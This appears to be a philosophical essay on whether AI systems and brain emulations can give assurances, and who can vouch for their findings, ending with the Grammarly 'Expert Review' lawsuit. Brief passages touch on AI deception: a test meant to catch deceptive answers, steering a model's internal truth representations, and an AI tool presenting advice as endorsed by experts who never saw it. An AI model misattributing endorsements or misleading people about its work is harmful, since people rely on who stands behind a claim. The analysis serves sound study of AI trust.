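A good reply to Lackey should explain what the manager ought to make of the responsible but unreliable colleague. Moran's two tiers give the sensible answer that the colleague's assurance is a candidate reason, but a bad one, because she has not met the background conditions. However, the original has given an assurance too, so only those conditions distinguish the two. Graham notes that Moran says little about how we gain knowledge from what people tell us, and is more concerned with what must be in place before we can believe or disbelieve a speaker. Moran may therefore be right about what telling is without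 having answered the manager's question.

In Hinchman's later work, as Nickel explains it, a speaker who gives an assurance takes responsibility for fitting it to what the hearer needs to know. Serena could do this by holding the leftovers to Henrik's stricter standard. The unreliable colleague could try to do the same for the manager by asking what sort of release the company is planning and adopting a stricter standard, but she could still miscount the answers. People can also fit a statement to someone's needs well or badly, so the manager would need the colleague to be reliable at that too.

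Wallbank and Reisner argue that a hearer's trust can itself give a reason to believe, but they agree with Lackey that trust resting on evidence adds no further reason. Suppose a coffee taster says she can taste what percentage of the ground coffee has dissolved in the cup, and you check her against an instrument and find her very accurate. When she then says 21%, her record and her statement together give you a reason to believe it. If you counted your trust in her as a further reason, you would be counting her record twice.

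Wallbank and Reisner give the example of an adult who cannot read and joins a literacy class. She can't tell how well her teacher reads, but she trusts him and learns the alphabet. Later, when she can read grammar books herself, she discovers that he has false beliefs about punctuation. Wallbank and Reisner think she had a good epistemic reason to believe him at the start, because trusting him helped her to learn. They call this a reason of epistemic facilitation. A student has such a reason only while she lacks evidence about the subject and about the teacher's expertise, and only if she has evidence that the relevant community regards him as an expert.

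This reply comes closer than the others to explaining why someone might reasonably believe an unreliable speaker. But the reason depends on the student's trust rather than the teacher's responsibility, and the community's good opinion of the teacher looks like ordinary evidence. The reply also suits a student better than a manager, who has to act on the figure in the morning. The student's early mistakes matter less because she can correct them later.

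Kallestrup (2020), in *The Epistemology of Testimonal Trust*, argues that assurance provides reasons that make a belief reasonable, while reliability provides reasons that make it likely to be true. If the manager had never seen the unreliable colleague's record, she might reasonably believe the colleague, as Wilma reasonably believed Fred. Once she has seen the record, the colleague's willingness to answer for the finding no longer seems to make belief reasonable. This suggests that belief seemed reasonable before only because people who take responsibility for what they say are usually right. Even if assurance alone could make belief reasonable, the manager needs a figure that is likely to be true.

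Putriningrum argues in *The Importance of Sincerity* that even if Moran is right that an assurance is a reason to believe, it is weak support by itself. People often speak sincerely before they have settled what they are prepared to stand by. This argument applies better to conversation than to a memo that someone spent an afternoon writing.

Nickel tests assurance views against the case of Diederik Stapel, a Dutch social psychologist and dean who was found in 2011 to have based much of his research on fraudulent data. Honest colleagues and doctoral students had worked with him and believed what he told them. He was highly trained, journals had vetted his work, and he had a reputation to defend. Nickel thinks assurance theorists have to approve of the colleagues' trust in Stapel, and he prefers a view on which science requires enough independent checking to greatly reduce the role of assurance.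 The case also raises a difficulty for evidential views, because Stapel's colleagues had plenty of evidence that he was reliable.

### Staking a reputation

Maitra and Nolan agree with assurance theorists that relationships between people are important in testimony, but they explain this in terms of evidence. On their staking view, a speaker risks his reputation as a source whenever he tells someone something, because he knows that people will be less inclined to believe him in future if he is wrong. His willingness to take that risk is some evidence that what he says is true. They compare this with betting. If you find out that a man has bet money on rain tomorrow, you have some evidence that it will rain, whether or not you trust him, and a larger bet is better evidence.

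Bayes' rule shows how this could work, again with invented numbers. Suppose a surprising finding has a prior probability of 0.2. The original would mention it over lunch with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.3 if false. He would put his name to it in a memo with probability 0.6 if it were true and 0.05 if false.

| What the original does | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards | Probability afterwards |
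|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the finding over lunch | 0.9 / 0.3 = 3 | 0.75 | about 0.43 |
| Signs a memo reporting it | 0.6 / 0.05 = 12 | 3 | 0.75 |

The researcher's signature is a strong reason to believe a finding, but only because he signs so few false ones. If a researcher signed everything he said, including casual remarks, his signature would give no further reason to believe any of it.

The staking view explains why we give more weight to what a friend says than to what a passer-by says, since a friend has to go on dealing with us. It also explains why we discount anonymous comments, and why we take "trust me on this" seriously, since the speaker is offering to lose more if she is wrong. Earl can see what Ben has at stake just as well as Kate can, so he gets the same evidence.

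It also leaves hearers responsible for their own beliefs. Suppose Betsy tells a friend that a road is a shortcut from Canberra to Sydney, and the friend passes this on to her driver, who gets lost. "But Betsy told me" is a poor excuse if the driver knows nothing about Betsy. The excuse is much better if the friend adds that Betsy has always given her good directions. The manager may send the board to the original for an explanation of the 94%, but the board can still ask her why she believed him.

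Maitra and Nolan consider the objection that a stranger who gives you directions has almost nothing at stake, yet you seem to learn the way from him. They answer that making a habit of being reliable is safer than working out each time whether it is worthwhile, and that you have other evidence about strangers. They also discuss a politician who has been right 25 times out of 25 and could get away with a mistake. They reply that people may remember errors better than successes, or give more weight to recent ones. Both replies are plausible, but they depend on facts about how people behave.

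A greater weakness is that a speaker risks little if nobody is likely to find out that he was wrong. Stapel built a reputation on invented data while nobody noticed. Other researchers can expose a false 94% by repeating the test, but mistaken sign-offs are harder to expose, so a sign-off may put less at risk than a finding does. Some speakers also have no reputation to lose. Maitra and Nolan begin their paper with a joke from the television comedy *Red Dwarf*, in which Rimmer reminds the robot Kryten that he has no reputation when Kryten offers to stake it.

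### Whether an assurance is just another kind of evidence

Graham suggests that assurance and evidence may not be rivals. If he tells you there is beer in the fridge, he takes responsibility for your believing the truth, and so gives you a different kind of reason from the one you get by watching him walk over to fetch another beer. But many philosophers use "evidence" and "reason" interchangeably, and on that usage his assurance is a distinctive kind of evidence. *Retraction and Testimonial Justification* adds that Ross and Moran use "evidence" only for things whose significance does not depend on anyone's intentions or authority, which is not how their opponents use the word.

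Only part of the dispute is therefore verbal. Suppose the manager knows that two researchers have identical records and would be equally likely to report the 94% figure if it were false. One researcher takes responsibility for the figure and the other declines to. An evidential theorist says that the manager should be equally confident in either case. Someone who thinks responsibility is a separate ground for belief has to say that the first researcher gives her something more. It is hard to see what that could be, since she is no more likely to end up with a true belief.

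The manager would also have to weigh the original's word against other things. Maitra and Nolan imagine two walkers whose friend has recommended a route that looks unpromising from the bottom of the hill. If the friend's word isn't evidence, it is unclear how they should weigh it against what they can see. The manager would have the same difficulty if the original told her 94% and the test software's log showed 88%. So the critics' argument seems stronger, at least about findings.

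*Hedged testimony* distinguishes the warrant that testimony gives the hearer from the responsibility the speaker takes on. If the critics are right, the manager can still demand the original's reasons and complain if he has none, but his taking responsibility gives her no extra reason to believe the 94% figure, except to the extent that people who expect to answer for their claims make fewer false ones. An emulation with an equally low error rate would then be just as believable about the figure, even if nobody could hold it to account.

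If critics of the assurance view are wrong, a speaker who takes responsibility for a claim gives the reader a reason to believe it that no track record can replace. A memo from an emulation would not give that reason unless the emulation, or someone else, could take responsibility for the memo's claims. On most versions of the view, the reader would still need the speaker to be reliable.

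## Can an emulation give its word?

Suppose the emulation's memo ends with "I stand by this". A human researcher who wrote that would be giving his word for the 94% figure. Philosophers disagree about whether a machine can do the same.

### The testimony gap

Most people who write about the ethics of AI think that machines cannot be morally responsible for what they do. If a driverless car kills someone, either a person is responsible or nobody is, and critics call the second possibility a responsibility gap. Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that supporters of this view have missed one of its consequences. Asserting something is also an action, so if machines cannot be responsible for their actions, they cannot assert anything. On their account, a machine's output then gives nobody a reason to believe anything until a person takes responsibility for it.

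Sparrow and Flenady call this the testimony gap. They point out that many worrying uses of AI consist of telling people things. A military system that only listed targets, which soldiers then routinely attacked, would be no less troubling than one that fired the weapons itself.

The claim that asserting is a responsible action comes from the philosopher Robert Brandom. He holds that someone who makes a claim commits herself to defending it with reasons and to accepting what follows from it. If she says that an object is made entirely of copper, she ought to agree that it conducts electricity and deny that it is made of aluminium. Some of these commitments are practical. Brandom imagines a two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire but makes no move to grab a favourite toy and leave. The child does not understand what she has said, so nobody needs to take it seriously. Similarly,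 a researcher who reports that a test catches 94% of deceptive answers ought to expect it to miss about 60 of the next 1,000 deceptive answers, and he would need to explain himself if he refused to use the test.

Brandom contrasts human speakers with a parrot trained to squawk "That is red!" whenever it sees something red. The parrot may be as accurate as a person, but it responds to red things much as a photocell responds to light, and it takes on none of the commitments that a human speaker does. Sparrow and Flenady think that AI outputs are like the parrot's squawks, and that nobody can blame a machine for being wrong.

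However, the parrot supports a weaker conclusion than Sparrow and Flenady's. Brandom allows that a listener who knows the parrot is reliable may conclude that there is something red in front of it. Sparrow and Flenady also accept that a person may watch a machine, find that its outputs track something, and form beliefs on that basis, provided she takes responsibility for doing so. This is hard to reconcile with their statement that a machine's outputs are "evidentially worthless" unless somebody vouches for them. If the manager had tested the emulation thoroughly, she could treat its report as evidence, like a thermometer reading. The argument shows only that she would lack an assurance, because she could not send the board to the emulation for a defence of the figure.

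### Bodies and commitments

Sparrow and Flenady argue that machines cannot be responsible because only something capable of remorse can be. We tell whether a wrongdoer feels remorse, or is merely annoyed at the consequences, partly from his face and tone of voice. A machine has no face or body in which we could see the difference, so they think that talk of its remorse, like talk of a filing cabinet's, has no clear meaning.

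Sparrow and Flenady admit that this explanation is controversial, and their argument does not depend on it. Anyone who accepts Brandom's account of assertion and thinks, for whatever reason, that machines cannot be responsible has to accept the testimony gap. But better technology affects the two parts of the argument very differently. An animated face would not persuade Sparrow and Flenady that a machine really feels something, because they think no amount of behaviour could show this. Brandom's requirements are largely about what a speaker can do with a claim, and machines have become better at this.

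In a footnote, Sparrow and Flenady say that a machine that could trace the connections between concepts as people do would not refute their argument if it could not act on those connections. ChatGPT could report that red things are coloured and not green, but it could not stop when a light turned red. AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by operating other software, now act on what they report. A coding agent that finds a failed test can rewrite the program and run the test again. If the emulation wrote that its sample was too small and then collected more cases, it would do better than the two-year-old.

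The footnote adds that nobody could hold ChatGPT responsible for failing to stop at the light. This is probably still true, but it can't support the claim that machines cannot be responsible, because it only repeats it. Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, rejects that claim. He argues that an AI system can be accountable if it is committed strongly enough to the relevant norms, and he proposes conditions for such commitment that researchers could test. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that responsibility for a chatbot's words seems to fit the chatbot better than any person, so either chatbots do not really speak or we need a broader notion of responsibility. A broader notion would help the manager only if it came with something she could use, such as an answer to her questions or a warning when the figure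 turned out to be wrong.

### Something to lose

In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) start from two requirements for assertion rather than from moral responsibility. A speaker's outputs must have a descriptive function, which roughly means that their purpose is to describe how things are, and the agents the speaker deals with must be able to sanction it. A language model trained only to predict text does not meet the first requirement. One trained further to give correct or well-sourced answers may meet it, but Butlin and Viebahn think that nobody can sanction such a model.

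According to Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, sanctioning on this account requires that listeners keep track of the speaker's credibility, that the speaker be sensitive to this, and that losing credibility be bad for the speaker. Butlin and Viebahn show why they want the last condition by imagining a thermometer with a button for reporting wrong readings. After enough complaints, it cleans and recalibrates itself. In a way it responds to its reputation, yet it does not seem to assert anything, and complaints do not seem to punish it. They do not define what it takes for something to be bad for a system, but they suggest that the system would probably have to be conscious, or to care about something in itself or its surroundings.

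The journal accepted Butlin and Viebahn's paper in April 2024, before AI agents were in wide use. The table applies their conditions to the thermometer and to both kinds of emulation.

| Condition | Thermometer with a button | Text-trained imitation working as an agent | Brain emulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its outputs have a descriptive function | Yes | Only if its developers trained it for accuracy as well as likeness | Probably, if the company uses it to find things out |
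| Others keep track of its credibility | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It is sensitive to this | Yes, by recalibrating | Yes, through further training and stored notes | Yes, much as the original is |
| Losing credibility is bad for it | No | Doubtful | Probably, if it has the original's concerns |

The case for descriptive function may be weaker for an emulated researcher than for an ordinary AI assistant, because developers often train assistants to be right. If the company rewarded the emulation only for being hard to tell apart from the original, "94%" would serve its function whenever the original would have written it, whether or not the test had caught 94%.

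Agents are more sensitive to their credibility than the chatbots of 2024 were, because a later session can load notes about earlier mistakes. It is less clear whether losing credibility is bad for them. An agent that nobody believes may be unable to finish its task, so one could say that it loses something it was working towards. But a chess program also does worse if its owner gives it less computing time, and few people think this is bad for the program. Butlin and Viebahn's verdict is less secure than it was, but it is still reasonable, because the agents' new abilities don't show that anything matters to them.

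The condition may also matter less to the manager than to a theory of assertion. If complaints make the thermometer more accurate, its readings become better evidence even though it has nothing to lose. A reputation is useful to her because it discourages false reports, and training might also reduce them in a system that has no interests.

### Closing the tab

A different argument against AI assertion concerns respect. Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, uses "assertion" for the way people pass on knowledge by giving their word. He thinks this requires a cooperative speaker, disposed to take the listener's goal into account and speak accordingly. He calls this disposition discursive respect and argues that people who are doing something together owe it to each other. Suppose you ask a lost-looking stranger at a station whether she needs help finding something.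 She begins to explain, and you wish her luck, saying you were only curious. You have failed to do your part in a conversation you started.

You would owe a colleague an apology or an explanation if you walked away while she was talking, but you owe a chatbot nothing if you close the browser tab while it is answering. Almotahari concludes that chatbots do not have discursive respect for us, because if they did, we would owe them the same respect. On this view, chatbots are therefore not cooperative speakers and cannot assert anything.

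The tab example is convincing, but it has another explanation. What we owe someone we interrupt depends partly on how the interruption affects them. A chatbot can pick up the conversation a week later as if nothing had happened, so closing the tab might be harmless even if the chatbot had taken great care over our question. Almotahari himself thinks that disrespect can make a person "feel small", that present language models are not vulnerable in this way, and that his argument would count in favour of a system that was. But then the models may lack the capacity to be hurt rather than attention to the listener's goal, and it is the attention that makes a speaker helpful.

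Almotahari also accepts that very accurate language models could pass on knowledge without discursive respect. He compares this with the signals macaques give each other. On this view, the manager could learn from the emulation that the test catches 94% of deceptive answers, but she would not be taking its word for it.

### What an imitation inherits

The original's papers were testimony when he published them. He presented them to readers as his findings, and readers could question him. Reynolds (2026) writes in *Grounding Without Corrective Control* that a language model trained on such texts inherits "artifacts of testimonial practice, not testimonial standing". An imitation can pick up the original's phrasing, his usual caution, and the effects of corrections he and his colleagues made before publication, but it doesn't acquire his position as someone who has taken responsibility for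 a claim.

Reynolds is mainly interested in whether a system can correct new mistakes. He distinguishes two kinds of answerability. A system has derivative answerability if past corrections shaped the text it learned from, while live answerability requires that a newly discovered error can affect what it produces now. Suppose an engineer tells the emulation that its sample included the 400 old cases, and it withdraws the 94% figure. In a chat without memory, the withdrawal lasts only as long as the conversation, so someone who asks the next morning may get 94% again.

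Reynolds lists five conditions a system must meet to repair such an error. In this case, information about the old cases must be able to reach the emulation. The emulation must be able to detect the conflict with its report, using a check that doesn't just repeat the original mistake. The conflict must be specific enough to show what needs changing, and the emulation must be able to improve the report in time. An agent with a lasting memory and access to the test's records could meet all five.

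This weakens part of an earlier objection. In *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, TsviBT (2025) argued that there is no mind behind such text that will correct itself, run experiments or take in new information. Agents now do some of this. But TsviBT also wanted speakers to stake their reputations on what they assert. Better tools can help an agent correct its claims without making it stake a reputation on them or take responsibility for the consequences of its errors.

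### Between a thermometer and a speaker

Many philosophers find it unsatisfactory to class a system that can explain and defend its reports with a thermometer. Williams and Bayne propose an intermediate class, proto-assertion, between a thermometer's readings and full assertion. They compare chatbots to a toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked what she did today. She may only partly understand the word, what the listener knows, and the rules about saying true things, but she is on her way to asserting.

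Williams and Bayne argue that most objections to AI assertion show only that chatbots have the relevant abilities in part. For example, critics say assertion requires a capacity for belief. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found patterns of activity inside two language models that tracked whether statements were true. When they shifted the activity along these patterns, the models treated false statements as true and true ones as false. Williams and Bayne take such findings as evidence of states somewhat like beliefs. They would not call the thermometer with a button a proto-asserter, because it cannot explain its readings or switch between reporting, asking and joking.

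Other philosophers, including Mitchell Green and Jan Michel, deny that anyone can partly perform a speech act, such as a promise. Williams and Bayne plausibly answer that children do not become speakers at one sharp moment, but this leaves unclear what a partial assertion gives the listener. A parent who hears a toddler say "zoo!" combines the word with what she knows about the day and concludes that the child went to the zoo. She treats the word as evidence and would hardly hold the toddler responsible for its truth. If the emulation is a proto-asserter in this sense, calling it one may describe it better without giving the manager an assurance she can rely on.

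Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, traces the difficulty to theories made for humans, which commonly assume that a testifier has intentions, can be assessed as a rational and responsible agent, and can be an object of trust. Elizabeth Fricker has called automated station announcements "fake testimony", though she accepts that a traveller who learns that the voice is automated still has her basis for believing it. Freiman and Boaz Miller had earlier suggested the term "quasi-testimony" for outputs that designers have made to resemble testimony closely enough, and that conform to a norm similar to those for human testimony.

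Freiman now proposes a category of AI-testimony with three conditions. The output must state something, no other human may be directly involved in generating and delivering it, and it must seem to the audience like something a human would produce. The memo's finding could meet all three whether the emulation ran the test or made up the number. Calling the finding AI-testimony therefore classifies it but gives the manager no reason to believe it. Weng Hong (2026), in *How is "AI testimony" possible?*, defends "technological testimony" and argues that Freiman's quasi-testimony is unnecessary. Dropping that term would simplify the vocabulary, but the manager would still need to know whether anyone takes responsibility for the memo.

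Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, objects that new categories do little to answer practical questions, such as when to defer to an AI system. He would keep the ordinary concept of testimony and treat the system as if it were a human testifier, as scientists use a model of one thing to reason about another. This works when the two share the features that matter to the question. The manager could use this approach to decide how much weight to give the emulation's track record, because a record of correct answers is informative for both humans and AI systems. But she could not use it to decide whether she may refer the board to the emulation, because that depends on whether the emulation is responsible, which is in doubt.

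In the talk *Rethinking Assertion in the Age of AI*, Marsili suggests that people disagree because they mean different things by assertion, and that machine utterances fit these conceptions to different degrees. This seems right about the memo. The emulation probably asserts that the test catches 94% of deceptive answers if asserting means presenting something as true, but the case is much weaker if it means taking on a responsibility. Pluralism explains why both answers are tempting, but an assurance theorist cannot choose freely between them, because her account of the manager's special reason requires the emulation to take on that responsibility.

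### Predicting an assurance

When an emulation trained on text writes "I stand by this", the words may be a prediction that the expert would say so in these circumstances. That prediction can be correct even though nobody stands by the claim. Similarly, you might know your neighbour well enough to predict correctly that she would promise to weed your garden if asked, but until she makes that promise, you have no right to complain if she doesn't do it.

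A prediction and an assurance can also be wrong independently of each other. The prediction is wrong if the original would have refused to stand by the figure. But if he would have overlooked the 400 old cases and signed the memo, the imitation predicted him correctly, even though the test caught only 90% of the new cases.

A good indication that the original expert would sign a finding can still be evidence for it, if he signs few false ones. But his signature is informative because he looks at the results first and refuses to sign if they are bad. An emulation that has not run the test lacks those results, so it can predict only that he would stand by whatever figure he found. The same is true of most researchers, and it gives no reason to believe the figure is 94% rather than 88%.

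Language models' judgments reflect much of what assurance involves. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested 12 models on sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is". In this puzzle, made famous by the philosopher G. E. Moore, the sentence could be true but is absurd to assert, because asserting something represents you as believing it. Overall, the models judged these sentences less sensible than ordinary ones and more sensible than contradictions, as people do. Their judgments also changed when a speaker was not asserting anything. When a character called Robin was only reading "The side gate is closed" from a worksheet before adding that she did not believe it, the models' acceptance of the sentence rose by an average of 53 percentage points if they reasoned before answering, and by 40 if they did not.

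The researchers then asked the models which sentences a speaker could say in various states of belief, and separately which states a speaker might be in when she said each sentence. The two sets of answers were inconsistent. The models' written reasoning suggested that they were recalling a rule about Moore's paradox and applying it. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models had learned the paradox "as a fact about sentences, not as a requirement on speakers". They tested eleven openly available models and Claude Haiku 5.5, so the strongest models might do better. The experiment also cannot show whether a system stands by its own reports, since the models were judging and choosing sentences in imagined situations. But it does show that a system can write a flawless assurance because it knows how assurances are worded.

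The memo can be compared to Robin's worksheet. An imitation that writes in the original's voice is in some ways like a pupil reading out someone else's line, except that it also composes the line. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, treats conversation with any chatbot as a kind of make-believe. On this view, "I stand by this" belongs to a character, like a diagnosis given by an actor playing a doctor. Williams and Bayne object that fictionalism treats a chatbot as merely a better prop than a calculator, although its inner workings seem closer to a speaker's. That objection is fair against fictionalism about chatbots in general, but an imitation of a particular researcher could have belief-like states and still be playing a part.

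The manager could ask the system to step out of its role, as an actor can. "I ran the test on 1,000 cases and it flagged 940" would then be a report of what the system did, which an engineer could compare with the logs. If the system would have reported 880 had the test flagged 880, keeps checking the sample afterwards, and warns the manager when it finds a problem, it does much of what a responsible researcher would do. An assurance theorist could still object that the system does these things without having undertaken to do them, as the researcher has. That difference may matter more for blame than for the truth of the figure.

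### An emulation that minds being wrong

A brain emulation would remove many of these doubts. It could remember the original's career, answer the manager's challenges, withdraw claims when she shows they are wrong, and seem mortified by its mistakes. Its "I stand by this" would come about in much the same way as the original's, not as a prediction of what somebody else would say.

The emulation would easily pass the tests that the parrot and the two-year-old fail. But Brandom also thinks the standing of a responsible speaker depends on recognition by others, much as someone has the standing of a good chess player only if the people she regards as good players recognise her as one. The emulation's colleagues would have to treat it as someone who can owe them reasons and whose criticisms deserve an answer. If they used it only as a faster way to search the original's memories, it might lack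 that standing even with all the right abilities.

Sparrow and Flenady's argument about bodies applies to a brain emulation as much as to any other machine, because the hardware could look like a filing cabinet. But the argument is less persuasive for an emulation. A person who cannot move her face and types with her eyes can still feel remorse and answer for what she writes. Sparrow and Flenady could reply that we understand her because we know how human beings normally express themselves. With an emulation, we would likewise know how the original person expressed remorse, and that the emulation reproduced the processes behind it. Someone who still denied that it could feel remorse would need a further argument about consciousness or living bodies.

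The arguments from interests and respect might even become reasons to think an emulation can give its word. Losing its colleagues' trust would presumably be bad for an emulation that cared about its work as the original does. Shutting the emulation off mid-sentence would seem at least rude, so by Almotahari's reasoning the emulation could be a cooperative speaker.

Reynolds's concern about correction would remain. If the company gave the emulation a summary of the results but no access to the records, the emulation could sincerely take responsibility for a figure it could not check. On Moran's account, this would be an assurance, but probably a bad reason to believe the figure.

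The company's control over the emulation creates another problem. Moran requires a speaker to give her word freely, and an emulation that expects deletion if it refuses to sign is hardly free. Even without threats, the company could run the emulation repeatedly from the same saved state and keep the answer it liked. If each run had an independent 5% chance (an invented figure) of approving an inadequate evaluation, the chance of at least one approval in 50 runs would be 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. The run that approved may have been honest and given its word as freely as any researcher, but the manager would be reading an assurance that somebody had selected for its content, so she should ask how many runs there were.

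### Whose word it would be

If a brain emulation can give its word about the 94% figure, it gives only its own word, not that of the person it was copied from. He has not seen the memo, had no chance to refuse, and may disagree with it. Someone who has his memories cannot put him under an obligation by writing "I". TsviBT similarly argues that text from a language model would not be the testimony of the person who publishes it, even if the model turned out to have a mind.

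Claims the original made before the scan are more complicated. Suppose he had vouched for the labels in a paper a year earlier. The emulation would remember doing so and could explain the reasons as well as the original could. Some philosophers think a person continues wherever enough of their memory and character continues, and they might say the original and the emulation are now both responsible for the labels. Others would say the emulation is a new individual who remembers someone else's commitment. This dispute matters most if the original has died, because on the first view the emulation might be the same person, still able to answer for his work. It matters less for the memo, since the original and the emulation had diverged before either could have known the result.

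A sign-off also requires the authority to give it. The emulation might have the original's judgment about what makes an evaluation adequate, but it would not automatically have his job. If the company had authorised only him to approve releases, the emulation's approval would be a colleague's opinion until someone gave the emulation that role.

Copying makes it harder to identify who gave an assurance. Suppose the company deletes the emulation and then starts a new copy from the original scan. The new copy does not remember running the test or writing the memo. It is in much the same position as the human expert who was scanned, who might well have written the memo but did not. It could study the records and vouch for the 94% figure, but that would be a new assurance. If the manager wants someone to answer the board's questions about the old one, she needs the company to keep the emulation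 that wrote the memo, along with its memory of the work.

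## Can a person or a company vouch for the emulation's findings and sign-offs?

The emulation may not need to vouch for the 94% figure if a person or company does. Philosophers use the term proxy assertion for cases where a person or organisation makes a claim through words that a system produces. Companies already do this. When a recorded voice at a station announces that a train will leave from platform 4, the railway is making the claim, and passengers can complain to the railway if the train leaves from platform 9.

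Butlin and Viebahn deny that present language models can assert anything themselves, but accept that people can use them to generate proxy assertions. Other philosophers think nearly all AI speech works this way. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* quotes Mitchell Green and Jan Michel, who attribute a language system's speech acts to the engineers who designed it. It also quotes Philip Nickel, who holds that people or companies are responsible for artificial speech, or else nobody is.

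### When a system speaks for someone

The railway example works because the railway knows which platform it means and has set up the recording to announce it. The engineers who built the emulation had no view on this evaluation and may never have heard of it, so it would be strange to say that they told the manager the test catches 94% of deceptive answers.

*Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* develops this difficulty with a hypothetical assistant, Alexa 2.0, which keeps learning from its owner after purchase. If she orders chocolate through it and receives socks, Amazon owes her an apology, since she was dealing with Amazon all along. But suppose she tells it to turn on the oven at six and comes home to cold food. Amazon's technicians inspect the device, find no fault, and remind her that it is still learning. They cannot find out why it failed and could not have predicted it.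 If the errors continue for months, Amazon has sold her a defective product. Until then, the paper argues, neither the company nor its engineers can reasonably answer for the particular things Alexa says.

This is a good objection to making developers the speakers of everything their systems produce, but it is weaker against someone who chooses to take responsibility for a particular statement. A publisher can guarantee an almanac that other people compiled, even though it didn't control or predict what they wrote, because it can have someone read the almanac before printing it. Nobody could read everything an assistant says in millions of kitchens, but the company could have a person check the two-sentence memo before it reaches the manager.

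A person or company could vouch for a particular claim or for the emulation's general reliability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the developer has found 97% of the emulation's reports to be correct and expects it to write 200 memos this year. The developer can honestly vouch for the 97%. If it vouched for each memo, it should expect to be wrong about six times, and if the errors are independent, the chance of all 200 being right is 0.97²⁰⁰, or about 0.2%. So vouching for the emulation in general does not amount to vouching for a memo's claim that this test catches 94%, which requires somebody to examine that memo.

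### Who is qualified to vouch

Sparrow and Flenady think a machine's output can justify other people's beliefs once a suitable person vouches for it. That person must be rational, willing, "appropriately qualified" and "appropriately situated". She usually also needs a way to tell whether the machine is working properly. She must be able to give and assess reasons, and others must recognise her as someone whose reasons count, perhaps because she belongs to a professional body or has a history of sound judgment.

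Sparrow and Flenady's conditions don't require the person vouching for a machine to explain how it works inside. It may be enough that someone with a record of sound judgment has watched the machine over time and found it reliable. This seems right, since few doctors could explain the electronics of a blood analyser. It also makes vouching possible for language models, which nobody can fully explain. But the conditions depend heavily on the community's judgment of who is qualified, and psychologists regarded Diederik Stapel as well qualified before they learned that he had fabricated data. Sparrow and Flenady accept that a community may later find its reliance irresponsible and withdraw it, much as a later judge can overturn a precedent.

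They also borrow a useful distinction from the philosopher John McDowell, between justifying a claim when challenged and excusing oneself for having made it. Suppose the manager reports the 94% to the board and a director asks how she knows. If she answers "the emulation said so", she is trying to excuse herself. To justify the claim, she would have to give reasons for relying on the emulation, such as its results on similar questions and an engineer's comparison of the memo with the logs.

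On their account the emulation cannot answer for the figure, so the manager still has to answer the director's question. She might deserve to be excused if, for example, the company had assured her that someone had checked the memo. The board would then have no reason to blame her, but her excuse would not give it any more reason to believe the figure.

A company can make whoever forwards an emulation's work responsible for its accuracy, so that every memo has a name on it. Sparrow and Flenady warn that people may end up answering for claims they never made and could not have vouched for. If the manager has neither the skill to check the memo nor the time to find someone who can, the rule gives the company somebody to blame without making the memo any more accurate.

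### The original, the developer and the user

Three parties might vouch for the memo: the original, the developer (the vendor or team that built the emulation), and the user who passes the claim on (here, the manager).

| Voucher | What they know | What they can check | What they can honestly take responsibility for |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original | The field and his own past work, but nothing about this memo until he reads it | The sampling plan, a selection of the labels, and whether the conclusion follows | The parts of the work he has examined |
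| The developer | What it trained the emulation on and how the emulation did in earlier tests | Which version wrote the memo, what instructions it had, and how many times it ran | How often the emulation is right on questions like those in the tests |
| The user | What the board will do with the figure, and that an emulation produced it | Whether records exist, and whether a qualified person has looked at them | An accurate account of where the figure came from and who checked it |

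Any researcher with the original's expertise could vouch for the memo, even though it is written in his voice, and another researcher might do it better. An argument that imitates his habits of thought may seem sound to him for that reason alone, and he may overlook the same problems in it that he overlooks in his own work. But he may be better placed to notice where the emulation has misapplied one of his methods.

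The developer has information that neither of the others can get without its help. It can find out whether someone ran the emulation fifty times and kept only the memo they liked. It also has an interest in the answer, so its word is more credible if an outsider can inspect the records.

The manager can add the least about the test, but how she passes the claim on can still do harm or good. If she tells the board "The test catches 94%," she is making her own assertion, and she couldn't defend it. She could instead say "The emulation reports 94%, and nobody has yet checked the sample," which she knows to be true and which gives the board a chance to ask for the check.

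A signature vouching for a report, like the original expert's own, is evidence only if the signer would sometimes refuse to sign. In an earlier example, the emulation's report raised the probability of a surprising finding from 0.2 to about 0.43, or odds of 0.75. Suppose a reviewer of such reports signs 95% of the true ones and 40% of the false ones. Her signature multiplies the odds by 0.95 / 0.4, or 2.375, which raises the probability to about 0.64. If she signed every report, her signature would leave the probability at 0.43, whatever her reputation.

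### The Grammarly case

People may also believe that an expert has vouched for something when the expert has never heard of it. In August 2025 the writing software Grammarly launched Expert Review, a feature that gave paying users AI-generated comments on their drafts under the names of well-known authors, journalists and scholars, including the novelist Stephen King and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Bloomberg Law's *Grammarly Sued Over Feature Touting Unwitting ‘Expert’ Feedback* (2026) reported the allegation that the experts neither knew about the feature nor consented to it.

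The investigative journalist Julia Angwin learned from another journalist's report that she was one of them, and on 11 March 2026 she sued Grammarly's owner, Superhuman. Her *Class Action Complaint* (2026) describes what a user saw. The software displayed "finding experts to review your piece" and then "Applying ideas from Julia Angwin", with a summary of her career. Her name appeared beside particular passages with short suggestions, such as to sharpen the opening. A user who clicked for more detail read that the suggestion was "inspired" by her.

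Superhuman disabled the feature on the day Angwin filed her suit. According to Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics’ identities* (2026), Superhuman's chief executive, Shishir Mehrotra, apologised and said that the company had announced the withdrawal before she filed, that few people had used the feature, and that her claims had no merit. Those claims concern the commercial use of people's names without consent under New York and California law, so a court could decide them without assessing the quality of the advice.

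Angwin said that the edits in her name made sentences worse and more complex, as LegalReader's *Journalist Sues Grammarly Over “Expert Review” AI Feature* (2026) reports. If she is right, her name was misleading evidence, since users who knew her work would have expected better advice than they got. The *Class Action Complaint* also mentions a user who takes the advice, gets a bad grade, and is displeased with Angwin. Such a user would be treating her as someone who had given her word, though she had no part in the advice.

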